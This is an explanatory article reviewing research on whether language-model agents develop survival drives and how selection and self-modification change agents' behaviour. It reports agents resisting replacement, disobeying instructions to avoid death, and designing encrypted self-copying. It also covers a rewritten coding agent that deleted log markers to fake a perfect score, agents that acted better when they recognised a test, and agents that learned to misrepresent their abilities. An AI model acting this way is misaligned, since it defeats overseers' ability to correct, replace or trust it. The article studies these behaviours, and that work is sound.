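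The researchers told the agents these rules but didn't tell them to survive or give them any other goal. At each step, an agent received its energy level, its age, the names of its parent and descendants, a list of agents that had attacked it, its own recent notes, and the positions of nearby food and agents. It then had to write a summary, its "thoughts and feelings", and an action. The response format included optional lines for sharing energy and for attacking another agent.

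They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors. The averages and spreads they report for the scarcity and treasure tests correspond to six runs per model in each condition.

### What the agents did

When food was plentiful, agents gathered it, reproduced and shared energy without being told to. Some models mostly looked after themselves, others gave energy away for the good of the group, and others produced offspring even when this left them worse off. Masumori and Ikegami rarely saw an agent ignore food. Their sample log does show one standing still with food two moves away, but it had 343 units of energy and little need to eat. In language that resembled a management report, it told its neighbours that it would coordinate gathering to optimise "colony sustainability".

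Under extreme scarcity, GPT-4o attacked in five of six runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in three. One attacker wrote, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in nearly every run. In many other runs, agents searched for food together until they all starved.

In another test, the researchers told an agent to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. One version had a safe path. In the other, they warned the agent that it had to cross a poison zone and would die soon after entering it. The table shows how often each model attacked under scarcity and how often it followed the treasure instruction. Where the researchers tried two wordings, the attack figure is the higher of the two.

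| Model | Attacked | Followed instruction, safe path | Followed instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None reported | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 100% | 83% |

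Only GPT-4o clearly both killed for food and avoided poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its runs but walked into the poison every time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked. If each model had a general drive to survive that varied in strength from model to model, the ones that killed for food should also have been the ones that avoided poison. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

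Six runs are also very few. A model that never attacks in six runs could still have a true attack rate of up to about 46%, at the 95% confidence level. The percentages therefore make the differences between individual models look much more certain than they are.

In the poison test, the models that always obeyed got about seven squares north on average, compared with about 14 on the safe path, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this might have turned back because a dead agent can't collect treasure, much as Russell's robot can't fetch coffee once it's switched off.

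### Drive, imitation or inference

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, and that models learn this reasoning when they learn to predict text. They call the result a survival instinct but say further research must establish whether it is a real goal or sophisticated pattern matching.

If the agents' drive to survive is intrinsic, they want to go on existing for its own sake. The best evidence for this is that several models disobeyed a direct instruction when obeying meant death. GPT-4o, for instance, followed the instruction in all six runs without that threat, but in only two with it.

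The agents might instead be imitating stories about scarcity. Starving characters in fiction fight, share their last meal or apologise before doing something terrible, and the agents did all of these. Models also show human-sounding behaviour when nothing threatens them. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. These agents repeatedly asked questions about themselves, which the paper attributes to training on human text rather than to self-awareness.

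The agents could also have been guessing what the researchers wanted. Someone who opens an unfamiliar board game and finds food tokens, an energy track and a rule for dying will assume that the aim is to stay alive, and can play that way without caring about the piece that represents them.

In the researchers' preliminary tests, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference. But when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in one run out of six instead of five. They took this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct rather than an attempt to win a game.

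All three explanations can account for this drop. A drive to survive would not apply if death happens only in a game, a story about people playing a game differs from one about a famine, and a game may have an aim other than survival. If the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its runs with or without the sentence.

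A better experiment would change the words, the goal and whose survival is at stake, one at a time:

| Change to the experiment | If the cause is a drive | If it is imitation | If it is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules but describe them in neutral words, without "die" or "kill" | Behaviour stays | Behaviour mostly disappears | Behaviour stays |
| Say that survival doesn't count and give another goal | Behaviour stays | Behaviour stays | Behaviour disappears |
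| Ask the model to advise another agent in the same position | Behaviour weakens | Behaviour stays | Behaviour stays |

Masumori and Ikegami don't report any of these three controls. Their treasure test gave the agents a goal but didn't tell them that survival was unimportant. The controls would be imperfect, since a model that imitates a character who strongly fears death may behave much like one that has the fear. But in a long competition, it would matter how easily the behaviour goes away. Rewriting the prompt would end an imitation that depends on the word "die", whereas a drive would persist even in situations that no story describes.

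### The same decision in two roles

A similar dispute arose over language models that resisted being shut down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported the resistance in 2025, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that conflicting instructions might explain it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem by checking whether a model contradicts itself.

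Researchers showed models the test scores of an AI system in use and of a slightly better replacement, then asked which one a company should choose. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement, with the same scores. The researchers counted it as self-preservation if the model recommended itself both times. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of 23 models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% for GPT-5.2 and 78% for the version of Grok 4 Fast without reasoning.

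A model that answered at random would score 25%, but it would also recommend against itself in both roles 25% of the time, which almost never happened. Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders. Their verdicts usually matched the ones they gave as the replacement, while the most biased models resisted replacement when they were the system in use. Caution about switching software therefore can't explain all of the bias.

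This is close to the role comparison missing from the grid experiment, but it doesn't separate a drive from imitation, because a model told that it is about to be replaced may write what a threatened employee would write. The bias was also easy to change. For one version of Qwen3-30B, an instruction to accept replacement reduced the rate from 77% to 32%, and a version trained to reason before answering had a rate of 33% without the instruction. When the researchers told the reasoning version that it was in an evaluation, its rate fell to 20%, so some models may behave better because they recognise the test.

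A low rate also doesn't guarantee good judgement. In a version with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models that scored worse.

### Studies with newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the grid experiment with 2026 models. *SocioVerse2* (2026) rebuilds Sugarscape with language models alongside the original rule-based agents, but it treats the simulation as a model of wealth inequality. Agents in other studies also risk running out of energy, but those studies differ from the grid experiment in most other ways.

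Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* comes closest. The company put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for about 15 days. They had to earn energy to stay alive, and the rules banned theft, violence and arson, although the agents were able to commit them. These figures come from one run that the company considers representative:

| Model in the town | Crimes | What happened to the agents |
|---|---|---|
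| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died within seven days |
| A mixture of models | 352 | Seven died |

Large differences between models remain. Peaceful agents survived in one town and died in another. The Claude agents committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but they did commit some in the mixed town. One agent in the study cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

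Fortune (2026) reported that the GPT-5-mini agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival". If so, the possibility of dying isn't enough to produce survival behaviour in every model. But *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026), the paper on the same platform, describes more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain buildings. The agents may have had a drive to survive but failed to work out how. Surviving in the grid experiment was much simpler, since an agent only had to walk to food it could see.

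Masumori and colleagues found a similar gap between trying to survive and managing to when they gave six agents access to the real internet. The agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each had a computing budget, and an agent that spent it all would "die". None earned enough to cover its computing, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. After about 12 weeks, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5, enough to run it for eight hours. The agents also designed a scheme to move an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine once the group had confirmed that its host had failed.

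Masumori and colleagues saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but people monitored the agents and could stop any of them. The researchers had also told the agents that they were "artificial life" and removed a default instruction that forbade self-preservation. Spontaneous activity rose sharply afterwards, though other changes during the deployment may have contributed. The project can't show what the agents would have done without this encouragement.

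Other experiments suggest that a stated purpose can outweigh survival. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026) told five small models to stay active and then asked them to maximise either their own energy or the group's. In the basic version, agents maximising their own energy never gave any away. When the goal was the group's energy, a small Gemma 4 model spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of five runs, which never happened when it worked for itself. When the models could sabotage others' jobs using little energy, only one did so, four times in all.

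The largest effect of wording comes from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five agents fish the same lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake eventually yields only 28 units, enough for four agents. The agents can pass laws, including laws that remove a member. Rehm also gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a fixed ballot on a law that would permanently remove one named agent.

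The models accepted their own removal on 4% of ballots when fish were plentiful and on 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. Under scarcity, a short note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The note about duty had almost no effect when fish were plentiful and removing someone would save nobody.

People also give up their lives when they believe that others depend on it, so these results don't rule out a drive to survive. But the models protected themselves much less consistently than a strong drive would suggest. When a law named the agent it would remove at once, they approved it 8% of the time. When the same removal would happen only in a later crisis and the ballot named nobody, they approved it 55% of the time. In those votes, they were as willing to pass laws that would remove themselves as laws that would remove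 another agent. Most of their written reasons mentioned the removal, so they had generally understood what the law would do, and an agent determined to survive would have had good reason to check whether it might be the one removed.

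## Breeding agents in software

The models that voted on their own removal behaved as their training and prompts led them to. No researcher copied the agents that did well and discarded the rest, so those experiments can't show how selection would have changed the agents' behavior. Biologists and computer scientists have studied selection with self-copying programs since about 1990, and more recently with language models.

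### Parasites that nobody wrote

Thomas Ray's *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray, a biologist, started it with one 80-instruction program that he had written while debugging the simulator. The program could only copy itself. Once about 375 copies had filled most of the memory, Tierra began deleting programs to make room, mainly those that were old or made many errors. New variants arose from random changes to single bits, mostly during copying.

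One such change could produce a parasite. The original program marked the start of its copying routine with a pattern of four instructions, and its own end with a similar pattern. A single altered bit turned the first pattern into the second. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much, so its offspring had no copying routine. But Tierra only stopped programs from changing each other's memory, not from running the code in it, so the offspring reproduced by running their neighbours' copying routines. They also had less to copy than their neighbours did.

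Some hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code, used that processor to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were close relatives, and some evolved into programs that could reproduce only in groups, which cheats later invaded. Ray attributes the cooperation to the programs' relatedness, which fits Hamilton's rule.

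According to the University of Delaware's magazine Messenger, the smallest program that evolved had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the original. The original was less than four times as long, so the smaller program's code must also have become more efficient. Selection for fast copying had shortened Spiegelman's RNA too. But the programs in Tierra were part of each other's environment, which led to exploitation and cooperation as well as shorter code.

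Tierra can't show what would happen to friendship or curiosity, since its first program had no drives to lose. It is better evidence that selection produces programs that exploit opportunities their designer didn't plan, even when no individual program is looking for them. Ray told the magazine, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types". He used a simulated computer partly because programs evolved for ordinary computers might spread like viruses and keep changing, which would make them hard to remove.

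Hu and Rong (2025) write in *Spore in the Wild* that Tierra and a similar system, Avida, stopped producing new kinds of behaviour once their programs had adapted to a simple, unchanging environment.

### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues bred language-model agents in a small simulated market. Each run had 20 agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. New agents inherited only this prompt.

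Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, an agent paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, it paid no fines but was charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and asked Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

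The agents couldn't plan for any of this. The researchers didn't tell them about the payments or that they could go bankrupt, and the agents received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Claude also didn't know the market's rules when it rewrote the prompts.

A third version had no market. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This version was a control because Claude might tend to rewrite prompts in a particular direction, an effect that belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes in transmission. With random removal, a trait does not systematically covary with the number of successors, so any consistent trend must come from the rewriting.

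The researchers ran each version ten times. The table gives averages for the first and last rounds:

| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the market with fines, an agent had to answer at least 80% of questions correctly to avoid losing money. At the initial accuracy of 37%, an agent lost an average of 215 units per round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. By the end, prompts included instructions to work step by step and check calculations. In the market that charged for tokens, prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

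Accuracy also rose without selection, although the rise was too uneven across runs to rule out chance. If the rewriting itself tends to raise accuracy, selection accounts for only about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Selection would also have worked against that tendency in the market that charged for tokens, so its effect there was probably larger than the fall from 37% to 10%. The increase in tokens in the market with fines was not clearly larger than the increase without selection.

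The fall in accuracy is the most important result, because this market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy directly. Agents that wrote less also worked through problems less fully, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy was about 0.8 in all three versions. More accurate agents therefore tended to have fewer successors. A drive could disappear in the same way. If friendly conversation takes more tokens, a market that charges for tokens would select against friendliness, even if customers liked it and it did no harm. A market that paid for something correlated with friendliness would preserve friendliness, also by accident.

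Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent calculators to the selfish systems that Hendrycks predicted, since these agents collect rewards while giving useless answers. The comparison fits his broad definition of selfishness, but the experiment didn't separately measure how selfish the agents became, nor did it measure deception or cooperation.

A market that pays in full for wrong sums is also unusual, because most buyers would notice the mistakes, so the result applies better to work that buyers can't easily check. The experiment was also short. It ran for 25 rounds, but a round was not a full generation, as the program replaced only about 19 agents per run in the market with fines and 50 in the other. Strong selection on a small population can evidently work within a few rounds of copying, but an experiment with one model and one type of problem can't show how strong selection is in the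 economy.

An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, tested cooperation. Agents played a game in which they could give resources to each other. After each of ten generations, the most successful half survived and passed on advice to new agents. Under this same selection rule, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. But the experiment had no control without selection, so the results may differ only because the models tended to rewrite their strategies in different directions.

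### Agents that pay for their own offspring

In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched Spore.fun, an attempt to breed agents outside the laboratory. Hu and Rong studied it by reading thousands of the original agent's social-media posts, tracing payments and interviewing two developers.

Each agent was a language model with a memory, a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. It ran inside protected hardware that stops even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program. It issued its own cryptocurrency, promoted it online, and used the money to rent computing power. The agent could reproduce if the currency's total value reached $500,000, but had to delete itself if that didn't happen within a set time, such as 14 days. Its offspring inherited a file of settings with random changes, for instance to how often they posted.

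The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one agents. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants were dead and the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. The 14 agents averaged 0.93 offspring, too few to sustain the population. Hu and Rong conclude that the experiment didn't produce open-ended evolution.

The agents did face predators: traders whose automated programs watched the agents' public wallets and bought up each new currency as soon as it appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers and ruined the launch. The first defence spread the money over seven trial launches and kept the one the traders had affected least. A later one launched currencies at random times and published the address only when the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong describe this as a rapid evolutionary arms race. But the developers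 wrote these defences, whereas in Tierra immunity arose from random changes and spread because immune programs left more copies.

The agents Adam and Eve had identical code but came to disagree about their offspring. When a developer suggested letting people contribute to the next generation's design, Adam posted that he wanted no features for human interaction in his line, while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then drew up different rules for the two families. Hu and Rong attribute the disagreement to the agents' different memories of online conversations and to chance in the model's output, rather than to conscious intention. Selection played no part, since neither attitude had yet helped an agent reproduce.

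People also had more influence on Spore.fun than its slogan that only AI may create AI implies. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), owners of a parent agent's currency voted on the characteristics of its offspring. The developers could shut down any agent, and the social-media company could suspend its account. Even so, *Conversable Complexity* (2026) treats the experiment as a step beyond closed simulations because the pressure on its agents came from markets and online attention instead of a fixed test.

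That pressure mostly rewarded popularity among speculators. One developer recalled that demand was so high that people put money into Adam's and Eve's currencies almost at once, before the agents' behaviour could have made much difference. With 14 agents and such large swings in demand, no one can tell whether any inherited setting helped. The agents' struggle to survive isn't evidence of a drive either, because the experiment's rules required it. Spore.fun is better evidence of how many people and companies a supposedly independent agent still depends on.

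### Change without selection

Adam and Eve changed through experience, which can happen to a single agent with no offspring or rivals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, making tools or reorganising the steps of their work. They call changes that lead to harmful behaviour "misevolution".

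In one experiment, an agent solved programming problems for three rounds and saved the strategies that worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the rounds, and 54.4% afterwards with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had tried to make the agent less careful. The agent had no memory when its refusals were first measured, so the longer prompt may explain part of the change.

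An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from success. In a simulation, a customer service agent behaved safely for dozens of conversations, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. In a related test, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 sets of memories in which an action had earned good feedback, each followed by a situation where that action would harm the user or the business. Models with these memories chose the harmful action about 72% of the time on average, while models without them never did. Instructing the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves lowered the rate to 51%.

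Tools and working methods caused similar problems. Across 25 test cases, agents running on eight models created or reused tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Reorganising an agent's workflow to improve its programming reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 36.3% to 5.6%. This result is closer to breeding than the others, because the software tried many versions of the workflow and kept the one that scored best. As with the silent calculators, the score did not cover the trait that changed, which here was refusal. The winning version made three attempts at each task and tended to choose the most detailed, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

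Ying and colleagues (2026), whose study Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, found something similar for deception. Their agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Again, each agent changed by itself, without selection among a population.

In the Price equation, all the changes within a single agent belong to the second term. They would become part of a competition if copies of the agent inherited them, and a memory file is easy to copy. The tests by Shao and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly measured caution. They show that a disposition produced by training can fade without competition from agents that lack it, but they don't show that a drive such as curiosity would weaken in the same way.

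### Three speeds of adaptation

Selection and learning can also work together. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, uses a mathematical model to compare three ways a population can adjust to a changed environment. In Darwinian evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour and only the sizes of the lineages change. In Lamarckian evolution, agents also learn and pass on what they learn. In agent-directed evolution, they can also try several altered versions of themselves in each generation and keep the best.

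Suppose that agents can prepare for a boom or a slump. In each generation, everyone faces the same conditions. Agents that prepared for the right one leave $m$ offspring each, and the others leave none. If a boom has probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of a lineage prepares for it, the lineage's expected growth per generation, measured in logarithms, is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

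A lineage that always prepares for a boom dies out in the first slump. The lineage that grows fastest divides its members in proportion to the odds, so that $f = p$. The growth that any other lineage gives up is

$$R_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

For small errors, this loss is proportional to the square of the difference between $f$ and $p$.

In the main example, the probability of a boom rises from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage with the new best behaviour, and the rest still follow the old one. This makes the old lineage grow about 8% less per generation. Learning closes 10% of the gap between the old behaviour and the best one in each generation. An altered version closes a further random share of it, up to half. The table shows how many generations each process needs, on average, to reduce the population's loss to a given fraction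 of its starting value:

| Remaining loss | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one version | Agent-directed, ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better-adapted lineage starts out so rare. If it started as half the population, reducing the loss to 1% would take about 40 generations instead of 145. If it were absent, Darwinian evolution would never reduce the loss that far, because the model has no mutation. Learning and search don't have this problem, because they can improve the old lineage without replacing it.

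Lo and Zhao prove this ranking for the long run only if learning is effective enough, which in this example means closing at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. If learning closed only 5%, Lamarckian evolution would still reduce the loss to 1% in about 45 generations. Darwinian evolution would eventually overtake it, but only after the loss had become immeasurably small.

These results describe a mathematical model, and a generation can last longer in one process than in another. If the agent can't test ten versions at the same time, testing them might take ten times as long as testing one. The model also assumes that learning moves agents in the right direction and that an outside evaluator can identify the best version.

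### Choosing which drives to keep

If the evaluator is wrong, a faster search reaches the wrong behaviour sooner. Suppose the model's evaluator gives its highest score to agents that prepare for a boom 55% of the time, when 60% would be best. Agents that test one altered version per generation get close to 55% in about six generations, and their test scores keep improving. From then on, they grow about half a percent less per generation than the rare lineage that prepares 60% of the time. Selection eventually corrects the mistake, but the rare lineage takes about 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

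The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites coding agents, has produced a small example of this kind of error. One test used markers in an agent's log to detect when the agent had only pretended to use a tool. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* reports that one rewritten agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Whoever evaluates the versions therefore strongly influences which drives survive. In the one-point example, selection took 460 generations to make work-only minds as common as sociable ones. But if a sociable mind can redesign itself and an employer judges the results by output, the first version without the wish for company could replace the original at once. The wish would disappear even though no lineage had died out.

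The mind might instead judge the versions itself. If it values its friends, it would reject any version that didn't value them, as Omohundro expects of agents that protect their goals. The agents in the model can't do this. They decide only how many versions to try, and their behaviour is a single number, so the model can't show what minds would want to keep.

It can, however, suggest how long they could keep it. A mind that insists on keeping a drive is like an agent with the wrong target, because both steer towards something other than the fastest growth. If the drive shifts the mind's behaviour from the best value of 60% to 59%, a rival lineage that starts as one agent in 10,000 would need about 44,000 generations to reach half the population. With a shift to 55%, the rival would need about 1,800.

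Small departures from the best behaviour last this long because the loss depends on the square of the departure. The loss from leisure may instead be proportional to the hours a mind takes off, in which case halving its leisure halves its disadvantage and only doubles the time its rivals need to displace it. A drive that changes how a mind works could therefore last much longer than one that takes time away from work.

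## Ways to stop or steer the selection

A drive that only slightly slows a mind's growth may last for tens of thousands of generations, but selection eventually removes it unless someone changes the conditions. Bostrom considers two ways to change them: preventing fitter variants from arising, and changing which variants are fit. The cases for and against both rest on argument, with some support from history and from recent events in AI development.

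Bostrom first rejects the view that we should let selection take its course because the fittest deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make the outcome good.

### Preventing unwanted variants

Exact copying wouldn't be enough, because new variants also arise in other ways and some people alive today would already put multiplying ahead of leisure. These people would have to disappear from the population, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to do this. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main remedy. It could still help where the harm is clear and prevention takes little effort. His example is a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

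### Taxing the fitter type

Laws and customs already affect who leaves successors, so a society could change them to favour eudaemonic minds. A ban on outsourcing one's thinking would be the crudest way and would lose everything that outsourcing does best. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. He would leave most other agents alone, since many would be harmless or useful, as many other species are to people. The dangerous agents are those that reduce the total room for eudaemonic minds.

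The sociable and work-only minds of the earlier example show how such a tax could work. Let a sociable mind produce 1 unit per generation and a work-only mind $1+g$ units, and suppose that both turn all their income into copies. A government takes a fraction $\tau$ of what the work-only minds produce and divides it among the sociable ones. The two types then grow equally fast when the sociable share of the population is

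$$s = \frac{\tau(1+g)}{g}$$

Each sociable mind's subsidy shrinks as the sociable share grows, so the work-only type gains ground when the share is above this level and the sociable type recovers when it is below. A fixed tax therefore holds the population at a fixed mixture, and the work-only type dies out only if the formula gives 1 or more.

| Output of a work-only mind | Tax that keeps half the population sociable | Tax that keeps a tenth sociable |
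|---|---|---|
| 1% more than a sociable mind | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10% more | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Twice as much | 25% | 5% |
| Ten times as much | 45% | 9% |

A 10% tax would keep at least a tenth of the population sociable however productive the other type became, because the sociable minds would receive a tenth of nearly everything. But the government would have to tell the types apart. A work-only mind that passed as sociable would escape the tax and collect the subsidy, so the scheme would favour minds that fake sociability. The government would therefore need reliable audits of minds, the same audits that could make play and art unnecessary as signals.

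Bostrom doubts that it would be enough for minds that value friendship to spend their own money on it, without a subsidy. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob eudaemonic ones, or persuade governments to pass unfair laws. Eudaemonic minds might also lose their values as they changed. He suggests reducing that risk with "safety pacts", in which an upload gives a trusted copy of itself the power to undo a modification that turns out badly. The survival of eudaemonic minds is also a public good. A million people may all want such minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

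### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

A single country could introduce this tax, but it would compete with countries that didn't. Suppose two countries start with equal populations, and work-only minds have the one-point advantage. One country uses the tax to keep half its population sociable, so it grows by 0.5% per generation. The other contains only work-only minds and grows by 1%. After a thousand generations, the country with the tax has about 0.7% of the total population. The tax stops selection among that country's citizens, but not selection between countries. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might give up the tax long before it fell behind.

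He concludes that only a singleton could sustain such a policy, because it would have no outside competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that included a way of enforcing itself. It wouldn't need to interfere much in people's lives, and it could allow experiments because it could still step in if one went badly.

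War between competing minds might also produce something like a singleton. If minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, rival coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic minds might get good terms from the side that eventually won. Bostrom considers this a destructive and dangerous way to reach an arrangement that people could try to create directly.

A singleton that settled space would have to stop selection from starting again in distant colonies. Bostrom suggests that every settler should have a basic desire to obey the singleton's core laws and to pass this desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. The checks would have to keep improving because even a small constant risk adds up. If each generation had a 1% chance of producing a rebel, the chance of at least one within 460 generations would be 99%. If the risk started at 1% and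 halved each generation, the chance of ever producing one would stay below 2%.

### Three ways to avoid an evolutionary future

Bostrom's conclusion assumes that a faster-growing rival can eventually overwhelm a slower one, and that rivals can't agree to hold back. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the AI governance researcher Guive Assadi treats both assumptions as open questions. He defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

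Farming shows how this can happen. The same land could feed more people by farming than by hunting and gathering. As populations grew and groups fought over land, farmers tended to win, and foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity. Even a band that refused to farm couldn't stop its neighbours from farming.

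Many people today live far better than either group did, so a direction that nobody chose can still have good results later. Assadi's definition leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad.

He names three conditions that could each prevent one. A world government, or strong coordination among many powers, could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. If neither existed, a strong defensive advantage might let a society ignore its competitors. Foragers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might also protect societies in space, although it isn't clear that defenders would have the advantage there.

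Coordination sometimes works without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves. On a much larger scale, countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

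Agreement is harder when nobody can make a promise binding. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide some disputed land 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The land makes the favoured country stronger, and it may then demand the rest. Assadi discusses a proposal that countries leave large deposits with a third party and lose them if they break an agreement. Rivals could also build machines together that enforce the agreement automatically, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked sound to anyone reading it but was rigged to give false results. The winning program would have accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons that it still had.

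Modern life may make people too confident that they can choose their own course. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels and survive, though this probably makes them less competitive. Assadi suggests that they can survive such choices because incomes are far above subsistence. Technology also changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to one level of technology before the next arrives. If growth and invention slowed, both protections against selection would weaken.

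### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. Let $W$ stand for a world government, $C$ for strong coordination, $D$ for a strong defensive advantage and $E$ for an evolutionary future. Then

$$P(E) \ge P(\text{no }W) \cdot P(\text{no }C \mid \text{no }W) \cdot P(\text{no }D \mid \text{no }W, \text{no }C)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that no lasting world government forms. If none forms, there is a 50% chance that coordination fails too, and if it does, a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage. An evolutionary future then has a probability of at least $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$.

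This is a minimum because each condition lets someone choose the future but doesn't ensure that anyone will. A world government might ignore the problem, or it might collapse after a million years, a small part of the time remaining.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent, which could be wrong. For example, if friendship made minds more productive, uncontrolled competition might lead to a future that people would have chosen anyway. If an evolutionary future were only 80% likely without the three conditions, the minimum would fall to 10%. It would also fall to 10% if the original assumption held but there was a 20% chance that humanity would die out, or lose control to AI systems, before any of this happened.

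The probabilities also depend on each other. The same hostility that prevents a world government could make other kinds of coordination fail, and raising the probability of that failure from 50% to 80% raises the result from 12.5% to 20%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but he argues that dismissing the possibility takes great confidence. Someone who keeps the last two figures at 50% would have to be 96% sure of a world government to get the minimum down to 1%.

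### Remedies inside AI development

Hendrycks looks for remedies that developers could begin to use now. Some concern the goals of AI systems, some constrain what the systems can do, and others concern the institutions around them.

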